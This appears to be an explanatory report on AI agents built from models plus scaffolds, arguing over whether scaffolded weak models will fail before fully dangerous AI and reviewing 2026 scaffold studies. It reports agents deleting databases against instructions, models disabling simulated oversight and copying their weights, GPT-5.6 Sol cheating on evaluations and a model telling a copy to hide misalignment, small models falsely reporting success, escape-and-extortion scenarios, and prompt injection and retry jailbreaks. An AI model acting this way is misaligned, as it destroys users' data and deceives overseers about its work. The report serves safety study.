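# Failures of AI systems built on less capable models, and why they may come before fully dangerous AI

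## What a scaffold is, and what makes a system dangerous

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous amounts of text and then build them into other software, such as chat windows, search pages and programming assistants. Since 2023, more and more of that software has let models act by passing their output to other programs, so that a line of text can run a command, send an email or delete a file. Safety researchers at first mostly tested models in isolation. Many now study the larger systems too, partly because of an argument that a system built on a fairly weak model could fail seriously before any model is dangerous on its own.

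### One call to a model

The smallest unit is a single call, in which the model takes in text (the prompt, or context) and returns text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model this way, as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. Nothing carries over to the next call. A chat feels continuous only because the chat software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a model alone cannot edit files, run tests or remember yesterday's session.

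The model at the core of a larger system is its base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term more narrowly, for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns general knowledge from billions of examples. In the wider sense, a base model has normally also been through later stages, including safety training, which makes it refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

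A model is "less capable" if it is clearly behind the strongest models of its time. GPT-4 was a leading model in March 2023 and is a weak one in October 2026. Companies also sell small, cheap models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, that are less capable than their flagship models from the day they come out. A claim about less capable models is therefore unclear without the model's name and a date.

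### The loop

A scaffold is the software around a model that writes its prompts, runs the actions it proposes, stores its memory and determines what happens next. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act in repeated steps towards a goal. The basic design has changed little since 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* to see how far models could get without help.

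1. The scaffold writes a prompt. It contains the goal, a list of the actions available (list a folder, open a file, delete a file) and the format for requesting them.
2. The model returns text: perhaps a sentence or two of reasoning, then a proposed action, such as listing the Pictures folder.
3. The scaffold picks the action out of that text and runs it. This is a tool call.
4. The laptop returns a result, in this case 4,000 file names.
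5. The scaffold adds the action and the result to its record of the task, which serves as the agent's short-term memory.
6. The scaffold builds the next prompt from the original goal and the record so far, and calls the model again.

The model now proposes comparing two files with similar names, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches some limit. The model only produces text, and the scaffold deletes the files on the laptop. In the 2023 tests, a human overseer often reviewed actions with side effects before the scaffold ran them, but the loop doesn't require this review.

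### Adding the parts one at a time

A single call to the model, with almost no scaffold, gives the laptop's owner advice on finding duplicate photos. The advice may be bad, but no photo is deleted unless a person follows it.

When a model has tools, its mistakes can delete data as well as produce wrong text. Tools also add unchecked text to the prompt, such as file names, web pages and emails. This text appears next to the owner's instructions, and an attacker can hide other instructions in it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection.

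Lasting memory lets one run affect later ones. In *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, Millidge (2023) compares the model to a computer's processor, the prompt to its fast working memory and an external database to its disk. An agent with such a database can store a note that everything in the folder "Old" is safe to delete. If the owner then moves wedding pictures into that folder, and the scaffold puts the note into a prompt three months later, the agent may delete them.

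A scaffold can raise a model's success rate by having it attempt a task repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and 20 attempts, the chance is about 64%. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts, which lowers the figure, and the scaffold needs some way to recognise the attempt that worked. The same calculation applies to unwanted outcomes, such as getting a model to comply with a request that it nearly always refuses.

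A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents, each of which has only the information about the task that its own prompt contains. Three of the four agents in the 2023 tests could hand tasks to subagents that started with a fresh context. In one test, Kinniment and colleagues told an agent to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a fake email. (The student had consented, and the testers intercepted the messages.) The agent delegated the background research without mentioning Harvard, and the subagent researched a different person with the same name. Someone reading only the research would have had no reason to object to it, because the mistake was in the agent's instructions to the subagent.

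### Model, scaffold and environment

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a set of tests for office agents, put these pieces into one expression:

S = (M, H, E)

M is the model, H is the harness, and E is the environment, which is whatever the actions can change, such as a file system, a database or a website. At turn *t* the environment is in a state *s_t*. The harness turns that state and the history so far into an observation for the model. The model returns text and possibly an action *a_t*, which must come from *A_H*, the set of actions the harness allows. If the action passes the harness's checks, the environment moves to a new state, *s_(t+1)*. For the laptop, *s_t* is the contents of the disk. If "delete" is removed from *A_H* and the agent has no other way to change files, the same model can no longer destroy any photos.

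In this report, "harness" means the same as "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble beforehand, such as the system prompt and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that runs it. It also finds that this distinction does not hold in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents while the agent works.

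Both M and H can have several parts. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, allow M to be several models, with the harness choosing which one acts at each step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that a safety assessment should cover the whole deployed system, including its tools, its memory and the humans in the loop. It objects on these grounds to Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving their overseers.

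The line between M and H is also less clear than the notation suggests. Developers now train their leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, and abilities that once needed a scaffold move into the model over time. Testing such a model alone leaves out the harness it was trained to work with.

### From AI services to coding agents

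The idea that powerful AI might come as a system of parts is older than language-model agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could arise from a broad collection of AI services, with agents as just one class of product among them. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he conceded that language models might make general agents easier to reach than he had thought. By then the testing group METR, then called ARC Evals, had described a much-discussed episode in which GPT-4 dealt with a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* explains that staff had helped the agent when it got stuck on things that seemed trivial. Without that kind of help, the agents of Kinniment and colleagues completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. In spring 2023, the open-source project AutoGPT showed Millidge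 and many others how easily anyone could wrap a model in a simple loop. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which work through whole software projects, followed in 2025 and 2026, as did scaffolds that divide work among several agents or models. The phrase "harness engineering" entered circulation only in February 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

### Model-level and system-level failures

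A failure is model-level if testing the model alone reveals it, and system-level if it appears only when the model is combined with tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents. Three cases show how well this distinction works.

If a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison and the model gives instructions, that is a model-level failure, and an ordinary question-and-answer test can find it.

The next case is an agent that deletes the wrong files, which has happened in real incidents. According to reports summarised by Bisconti and colleagues, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, affecting records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude, deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS along with its backups. An OpenClaw agent began emptying the inbox of a security researcher at Meta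 who had told it to wait for approval.

A model alone cannot delete anything, so the harm in all three cases is system-level. It is harder to tell whether the model or the scaffold caused it, but one way is to give the model the same prompt without tools and read what it proposes. If the prompt plainly forbids the deletion and the model proposes it anyway, the bad judgement came from the model and the scaffold only carried it out. If the prohibition had dropped out of the prompt, the scaffold caused the failure. This can easily happen. The simplest agent in the 2023 tests, for example, automatically discarded its earliest actions once the record grew too long.

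*AI Safety* (2026) sorts failures by cause. It defines model-level failures as patterns in how a model interprets and pursues a goal, and system-level failures as weaknesses in the scaffold, infrastructure, permissions and oversight. By these definitions, a deletion can be both a model-level and a system-level failure. Sorting failures by where they first appear is cruder, but outsiders can do it with a test, whereas tracing a cause usually requires logs that only the developer or the customer has.

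In the last case, two outputs are harmful only in combination. One agent posts an encrypted copy of a customer list, and another posts a random-looking string that happens to be the password. A reviewer could correctly approve each post on its own, and the customers' data would still be public. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. The proof constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together.

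This result shows what can happen in a mathematical model, and it doesn't estimate how often real agents combine badly. A group of agents is itself a bigger agent, and in a bounded version of the setting, one can still check whether the agents combine badly by running all *n* of them together for *N^n* steps, where *N* depends on the limits placed on them. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of agents. If *N* is 1,000, two agents take a million steps and three take a billion.

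### What "fully dangerous" requires

A fully dangerous system is one that could cause a catastrophe by itself and that people could not reliably stop. It would need several things at once.

To be dangerous, an AI system would first need to be able to plan over long periods, deceive people, recognise when it is being tested and get round monitoring. It would also need access, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* breaks down into how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. It would need persistence, meaning the ability to keep running. Kinniment and colleagues described a demanding form of this, in which a system earns money, buys computing power, installs itself on new machines and changes its approach when a plan fails. Finally, the system would have to resist being stopped, by hiding what it does, disabling oversight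 or deterring the people who try to shut it down.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds propensity, meaning the system must tend to use these abilities against human control. This tendency could come from training that went wrong or from a person instructing the system to do it.

Access depends less on the model than the other requirements do. It is part of H and E, and an administrator can widen it in a minute.

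Laboratory tests have produced parts of the rest. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight, and in one study a model copied what had been presented to it as its own weights to a new server. The report nevertheless judged that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that judgement in August 2026, but its cited source is the report, whose evidence stops before December 2025. The field moves fast enough that the judgement may be out of date.

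Danger also comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and drew three bands:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and too small to count as a national-level event under the economic threshold that US agencies use.
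- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

They warn that the boundaries are not exact, but the three deletions clearly count as deviations, even though they were bad for the people who lost data. A fully dangerous system would fall near the top of the bounded band or above it. Between the deletions and that level, there could be many failures that do serious damage but that people can still stop.

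## Why scaffolded systems might fail first

No single author seems to have set out the whole case for expecting the first serious failures from scaffolded systems built on less capable models. Parts of it appear in forum posts and essays, several of them from spring and summer 2023, soon after AutoGPT appeared. The version below is a reconstruction from those parts:

1. A scaffold lifts a system above the level of its model.
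2. Tests and safeguards attach mostly to models, so much of what the scaffold adds goes unchecked.
3. Less capable models are cheaper, more widespread and less guarded, so more systems with real access run on them.
4. People notice when such systems fail, because the systems are bad at hiding their failures and at recovering from them.

The conclusion is that the first serious failures will come from scaffolded systems. The four premises make this more likely but don't guarantee it, so a critic could accept them all and still doubt the conclusion.

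### What a scaffold adds to a weak model

*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from April 2023, predicted that the new agent loops would very likely make the models inside them effectively much more intelligent. The first versions were limited and error-prone, but programmers had written them in days, so the post also predicted quick improvement.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who published a long analysis of language models the same year, argued that a model sets no natural ceiling on what a system built around it can do. In principle, someone could write any old-fashioned, rule-based AI program as a scaffold and leave the model almost nothing to do. Nobody would build such a system, but its abilities would come almost entirely from the scaffold, so the model's latent potential would not limit them.

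However, scaffolds also improve strong models. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that hands work to subagents. The benchmark scores agents on command-line work.

The premise is that a weak model is more capable in a harness than in a plain chat window. With a good enough harness, it may even match or exceed a stronger model in a chat window, but it usually won't match the stronger model in the same harness. So the premise gives a reason to expect danger from systems before any model is dangerous on its own, however much capability the harness adds. But any reason to expect that danger from weak models in particular has to come from how people use them.

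### Tests that stop at the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people in AI treat safety as a property of models so automatically that they rarely state the assumption. They say it leads companies to pay testers to attack a model before its release, researchers to try to repair the brittle training that makes models refuse, and policymakers to look for an amount of training computation above which a model needs regulation.

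Safety engineers in older industries assess a system for the specific conditions in which it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety and give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. They call most safety work on leading language models upstream safety. It includes testing whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. An upstream test can't show whether somebody will later connect the model to a laptop and let it delete photos.

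Cullen (2024) argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. This is a fair point against the premise, because a safeguard inside the model is carried into any system that uses the model. Many tests of models, including METR's, also already use a scaffold.

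A more basic problem is that the lack of checks explains why a failure might surprise people, but not why the system would fail at all. An unchecked part may still be safe, and a restrictive harness may even make the system safer than tests of the model would suggest.

### Cheap models with real access

Cotton-Barratt estimated that, in mid-2023, GPT-4 could produce as much text as a person types in an hour for about $0.60, perhaps 5% of the minimum wage in a rich country. GPT-4 was a leading model then, and weaker models could cost even less. *Agentized LLMs* expected that anyone would be able to run a weak general agent, whether to manage a social media account or to try to destroy humanity. Someone had already tried the latter with ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT, though the post judged it too stupid to get very far. *Agentic Mess*, a fictional failure story from 2023, starts with open-source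 developers adding lasting memory to existing models, and a network of specialised agents emerges from their work.

Numbers matter a great deal here. Suppose a million agents run on cheap models, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a serious failure this year, and a thousand agents run on the strongest model, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The expected numbers of failures are 10 and 1. A cheap model would then probably fail first, even though any single agent on the strong model is a hundred times riskier. (These figures are invented.)

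But people tend to give more capable agents more access. A company is more likely to let an agent handle its payments if the agent is good at the job. If the million cheap agents mostly sort photos and draft emails, few of them can fail seriously, and the 1-in-100,000 figure is far too high.

Cheaper models also aren't always less guarded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and adapts its safeguards to each model. The premise that cheaper models are less guarded fits open-weight models better, because anyone can download these and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them or switch them off.

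### Failures that people notice

*On AutoGPT*, an essay from April 2023, described agents that got distracted, got stuck in loops and left tasks half-finished, and judged them harmless for now. An agent like that would be bad at covering up a theft. It also writes its plans in English, so its owner can read them in the log.

This makes the failures of weak systems easier to see. If stronger systems fail quietly, the first known failures will come from weak ones, even if stronger ones failed earlier. Anyone who uses the premise to predict which systems will fail first is therefore partly predicting which failures will be reported.

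Readable logs may also help less than they seem to. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a forum post from June 2023, described plain-language communication between a system's parts as an obvious benefit, but warned that people may misread language that looks clear, even before anything has pushed the system to obscure its meaning. The victim of a break-in may also have no log to read and no way of knowing that an agent was responsible.

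People may also notice a failure without being able to stop it. If an agent calls a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can stop it by banning the account. No company can do the same to an agent running on an open-weight model, and the argument about cheap, unguarded models was strongest for open-weight models.

### Three meanings of "first"

How good the argument is depends on what counts as the first failure.

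In a laboratory, researchers choose the model, the tools and the instructions, so they can produce failures that no user has seen. The order in which papers report those failures depends heavily on what researchers chose to study, and many study the newest and strongest models. A laboratory failure on a weak model shows that the failure is possible at that level of capability, but little about which systems will cause trouble outside the laboratory.

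In public use, a first failure is one that affects people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, such as the customers of the firms that lost databases. The argument that scaffolded systems might fail first is strongest here, because the number of agents and their permissions matter most in public use. However, developers use their strongest models internally before release, which can give those models an earlier chance to fail. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentions incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its internal use.

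The claim that weaker systems will fail first is hardest to defend for serious harm. A million agents that can each lose a folder of photos would not cause a catastrophe unless they failed together. To do great damage, a system needs enough capability to reach what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, and the strongest models in the best scaffolds should reach it first. A weak model could reach it earlier only if people gave it much more dangerous access or far fewer safeguards. This is possible, but it is a much narrower claim than that weak systems will fail first in public use.

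### Christiano's case for agents made of weak models

In mid-2023, Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the project that became METR, published a defence of sharing information about agents. It seems at first to contradict the argument, because he thought progress on agents was probably good for safety.

Christiano had in mind agents made of language-model calls, each of which solves a task people can understand and passes on a result people can read. Such an agent pursues a goal by taking steps that a person would rate highly. The model's predictions of what people would do affect every step, and Christiano thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a subplan that people found unacceptable. Dividing a task into understandable pieces also makes it easier to see what the system is doing and gives people more places to intervene.

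The other main reason was that smaller models should be less prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Christiano linked this risk to the complexity of the model that developers optimise as a whole. With better agents, developers can reach any given level of capability using weaker models. He concluded that, at a fixed level of capability, AI is safer the more it relies on agents and the less on larger models.

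Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued at greater length, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, that agents of this kind help with the standard problems of alignment. In the discussion below their essay, the defence was that some ways of setting up language agents are safer, even if others are not. That is reasonable as a claim about design but not very reassuring about early failures, because the first one is likely to come from one of the worst set-ups in use.

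A composed agent can be safer than a single large model of equal capability and still fail earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a composed agent reaches some useful level of capability in 2027 and a single large model reaches it only in 2029. At that level, the agent has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure and the large model has a 6% chance, so the agent is safer. But until 2029, the best single model available is less capable and has only a 1% chance per year. The agent is the riskiest system around for those two years, so a first failure would most likely come from it. In this example, Christiano's claim about safety and the argument about timing are both correct.

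Christiano acknowledged in a footnote that agents might bring new risks at least as large as the familiar ones. He saw this as a reason to explore them sooner and to be more sceptical about giving today's alignment research more time, since that research would then be aimed at the wrong problem. *On AutoGPT* had argued similarly a few months earlier that people would turn models into agents whatever anyone advised, so it was better to do it while the models were weak and hope for "fire alarms" and a chance to correct mistakes. Both positions assume that early failures would teach people something about later systems.

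### Overhang

Christiano also worried about the effects of neglecting agents. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, a small extra investment could later produce a big jump in what AI could do. This is called an overhang: existing models have latent capability that modestly better scaffolds would quickly release.

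His estimates can be put as a simple sum. If better agents speed up AI progress by one day now, Christiano guessed, about half a day of that comes back later, because somebody has already made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought that a day for technical safety work is probably worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful, since researchers can then study systems closer to the ones they worry about. Let *b* be the time that comes back and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net benefit is

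*bv* − 1

With *b* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the net gain is zero, which fits Christiano's description of faster agent progress as neutral or maybe positive. At *v* = 4, which he might accept for policy work, the gain is one present day. But if *b* is close to 0, faster agent progress is a loss for any plausible *v*.

One commenter objected that people working on agents now also learn how to build powerful agents later, which would make *b* smaller. Another pointed out that the trade makes sense only if the next jump in capability is unlikely to be fatal.

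An overhang makes the testing problem worse, because a developer may find a model safe at release, and a better scaffold may then make the same model dangerous a year later, with no new release to prompt another test. An overhang also makes early failures less likely to be small. The hope that weak agents will fail visibly and people will learn from it depends on scaffolds improving steadily alongside the models. If scaffolds stagnate and then improve suddenly, the first serious failure could come from a system that is already very capable.

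### Cotton-Barratt's early risk

Cotton-Barratt shared much of Christiano's optimism. He thought an agent whose goal-seeking comes from its scaffold is promising for safety, because people can read its thoughts and can read and change its goals. But he still listed misalignment in early language-model agents as a danger separate from later ones such as the automation of AI research.

The danger begins once agents can copy themselves and keep running without help. If nobody has prepared for this, such agents could escape and remain at large. Cotton-Barratt suggested that they might damage public debate so that nobody organised an effort to find them and shut them down. They might also bribe and extort people to build power, as an "AI-run mafia".

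When this first became possible, he did not think it credible that the agents could out-compete the rest of civilisation at improving AI or directly cause a global catastrophe. But they might make other risks worse, because a society busy dealing with AI-run extortion and corrupted public debate would handle the next danger badly. More competent agents could later threaten a catastrophe directly if people still hadn't learned to manage them.

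This is probably the closest any of these writers came to the argument's conclusion, because it describes early agents that do serious damage short of catastrophe. But it doesn't describe them as running on weak models. They copy themselves and extort people, which is well beyond anything AutoGPT could do, so "early" here means early compared with more dangerous AI, and the agents might well use the best models of their day.

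Cotton-Barratt's remedies were also specific to these agents: monitoring what models can do, conventions against releasing certain kinds of agent, limits on who can use the leading models, and defences that make it hard for an escaped agent to gain power. Limiting access to leading models would do little about weak ones already on people's hard drives.

### Would developers build agents from readable parts?

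Christiano's safety case assumes that developers will make agents by connecting parts that people can read. Oliver Habryka, of the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that they probably wouldn't. He said that AutoGPT did not work, and that he knew of hardly any task on which handing subproblems to separate processes did better than a well-written prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end instead, by putting a model in complicated, game-like environments and rewarding it for results on long tasks. More of the planning would then take place inside the model. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align.

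Christiano answered that models already did better when they reasoned step by step in text, and he would bet that the gaps between immediate answers, written reasoning and tool use would widen. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among model calls that each receive only part of it would help about as much as written reasoning had. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference.

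Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well using detailed prompts and several separate components. When its developers removed components, it performed worse. The commenter argued that because training is expensive, somebody will build a passable scaffold for many tasks before anyone trains a model to do them well. This point is about timing, so it supports the argument even if Habryka was right about where the field would end up.

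By the end of 2024, Habryka's prediction looked more accurate than Christiano's. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from that December, noted reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, had been key to training recent models such as OpenAI's o3. This matched what OpenAI had officially reported about o1. Developers have since gone further and trained their leading models inside harnesses. But Christiano had also predicted that models trained this way would still reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and this prediction has been more accurate. METR was able to use GPT-5.6 Sol with its raw written reasoning visible.

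End-to-end training weakens the claim that agents are safer at equal capability, because less of the work happens between parts that people can read. Cotton-Barratt had also noticed that if a mixed system gets its goals from training while its scaffold displays its thoughts, it may have an incentive to misrepresent those thoughts. End-to-end training probably also shortens the lead that a clever scaffold can give a weak model, since large companies can train the same ability directly into their best models. People who can't afford to train a model still have only scaffolds.

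### Reward hacking came early

It seemed to Christiano that agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking (scoring well on a measure of success in ways its designers did not intend), a forecast that can now be checked. He reasoned that people give an agent like AutoGPT its goal in words, so nothing forces them to turn the goal into a number that the agent could game.

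A commenter pointed out that a scaffold can make cheating common in a system's output even when the underlying model rarely cheats. Suppose one model proposes solutions, another scores them, and the scaffold retries until a proposal passes. If 5% of attempts are correct, 5% are cheats that fool the scorer, and 90% are honest failures that the scorer rejects, then half of the accepted solutions are cheats. The retries and the imperfect scorer are enough to cause this, without anyone training the first model to cheat.

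In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

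There was so much cheating that METR could not measure the model's ability properly. Its usual measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
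| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) noted that the lowest figure is roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Whether this refutes Christiano depends on what "human-level usefulness" means. If it means doing a researcher's whole job, his expectation was wrong, because serious reward hacking has already appeared and METR does not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. If it only means being useful on programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, that usefulness and serious reward hacking may have arrived at about the same time, and one report is not enough to establish which came first. Sol is also probably not the kind of agent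 he had in mind, because OpenAI's reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Habryka's objection would then explain why Christiano's expectation failed, since it was about agents made of readable steps and the industry built something else. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the test set-up may account for some of the cheating.

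The result is also awkward for the larger argument. Sol was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and it was in a laboratory when it set METR's record for cheating. Its misbehaviour was also fairly easy to see, so visible failures are not limited to weak systems. METR found this visibility reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report, but METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions.

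## How much a scaffold adds to a weaker model

The first premise, that a scaffold makes a system more capable than its model alone, is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can keep a model fixed, change the scaffold and compare the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found large effects. They disagree about which models benefit most, which matters because the argument depends on what scaffolds do for weaker models.

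Guo and colleagues divide a scaffold's work into six jobs: deciding what the model observes, assembling its context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the task and verifying results. Four techniques recur in the experiments, each involving more than one of these jobs.

### Splitting the task

A model that works through a long task in one conversation has to keep track of the goal, the plan and perhaps hundreds of earlier results. A scaffold can instead give each part of the task a separate call to the model with a short prompt.

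Whether this helps depends on how the scaffold divides the work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program after trying out a working copy. The study started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model can only type commands, and added one component at a time. It used Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest models in the study from each of two Chinese model families.

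Subagents raised the two scores by 5.91 and 4.46 points when they had three specific jobs: studying how the original program behaves, comparing the copy with it and reviewing the finished work. Subagents for general stages of software development, such as design and code writing, lowered both scores. Hu and colleagues suspect that delegating these general stages added overhead and produced work that didn't fit the task's detailed requirements.

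Shortening the agent's history also lowered its scores, by 4.86 and 3.85 points, while cutting the text in the prompts by 54% and 77%. The scores probably fell because the agent lost requirements that it needed later.

### Tools

A tool lets ordinary software do a step that the model does unreliably. In the same experiment, four simple tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files added 4.57 and 3.54 points. The models could already do all of this by typing commands, so the tools only reduced the number of ways to get a simple action wrong.

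The scaffold can determine whether a very small model gets any work done. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five scaffolds on models small enough for one consumer graphics card. One model had 0.75 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In one run, it tried to list a folder by typing a command, which failed because the folder's path contained a space. The model sent the command 274 times, all but one of them identical, until the error messages filled its context. With Mingbird, Wang and Huang's own scaffold, which has a built-in tool for listing folders, the model scored 0.786 out of 1 on the same task.

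### Checking

Small models often stop early and report success. In Wang and Huang's main set of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files on disk, and 85 of those had ended normally. A scaffold that treated a normal ending as success would have accepted all 85.

Mingbird therefore inspects the files before it accepts the work as finished. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) report that these checks added 0.152 to the score on eighteen tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.064 to 0.246. In their study of model sizes, however, turning the checks off made no clear difference at any of four sizes.

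A cruder rule did more for the smallest model. Mingbird blocks an action once the model has repeated it too many times, and removing this rule lowered the average score by 0.411. The exact figure is unreliable, because rerunning a task with a model this small changed the score by 0.37 on average. The output files are stronger evidence. On eight of the eighteen tasks, the model produced a required file only when the rule was on, and it never produced one only when the rule was off. So for models this weak, much of the scaffold's value is in stopping them from getting stuck.

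### Repeated attempts

As before, if each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 5% and *k* at 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time. Fourteen attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 90 attempts give a 99% chance. If each attempt by a weak model costs a fiftieth as much as one by a strong model, 50 attempts by the weak model cost the same as one by the strong model.

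The formula is useful only under two conditions. The scaffold must be able to recognise a success. Suppose it stops at the first attempt that passes a check, and the check passes every correct attempt but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The attempt it accepts is then correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 5%, an attempt that passes the check has an 84% chance of being correct if the check passes 1% of wrong attempts, but only a 34% chance if it passes 10% of them. More retries don't raise these percentages, because they produce more false passes along with more successes. Programs with good tests come close to having a reliable check, as do many computer attacks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Essays and business plans have no check that reliable.

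Repeated attempts also help only if they don't all fail in the same way. The 274 failed attempts to list a folder, for example, were no more useful than a single attempt. A success rate of 5% might mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, in which case 50 attempts per task would raise the overall success rate to 92%. But it might also mean that the model succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others, in which case 50 attempts would raise it only to 10%.

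### The elicitation gap

Because testers never know the best possible scaffold for a model, a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The difference between its score in the test and its score in a better scaffold is the elicitation gap. If *A*(M, H) is the accuracy of model M in harness H, and H* is the best harness anyone has found for it, the gap is

*A*(M, H*) − *A*(M, H)

The gap can grow after a model's release, whenever somebody finds a better H*. This is how an overhang would be released.

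On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with much more. METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds for this reason. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest.

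Starace set out to measure the gap under controlled conditions, and published the hypotheses before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 139 tasks from its two easier levels and ran each one three times, with five models in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
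- a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater
- a scaffold that has the model write a plan without tools, then passes the plan to a fresh prompt that carries it out.

The biggest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder tasks in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Later papers quote this 28-point gap, but it leaves out runs that broke because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is only 14 points. The plain loop also had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so the written plans may have made up for some of the thinking that the models would normally do themselves.

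Other models varied less. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5's scores differed by 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's by 17. But Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Wang and Huang summarise, compared six scaffolds on three lightweight coding models and found differences of up to 44 points for a single model.

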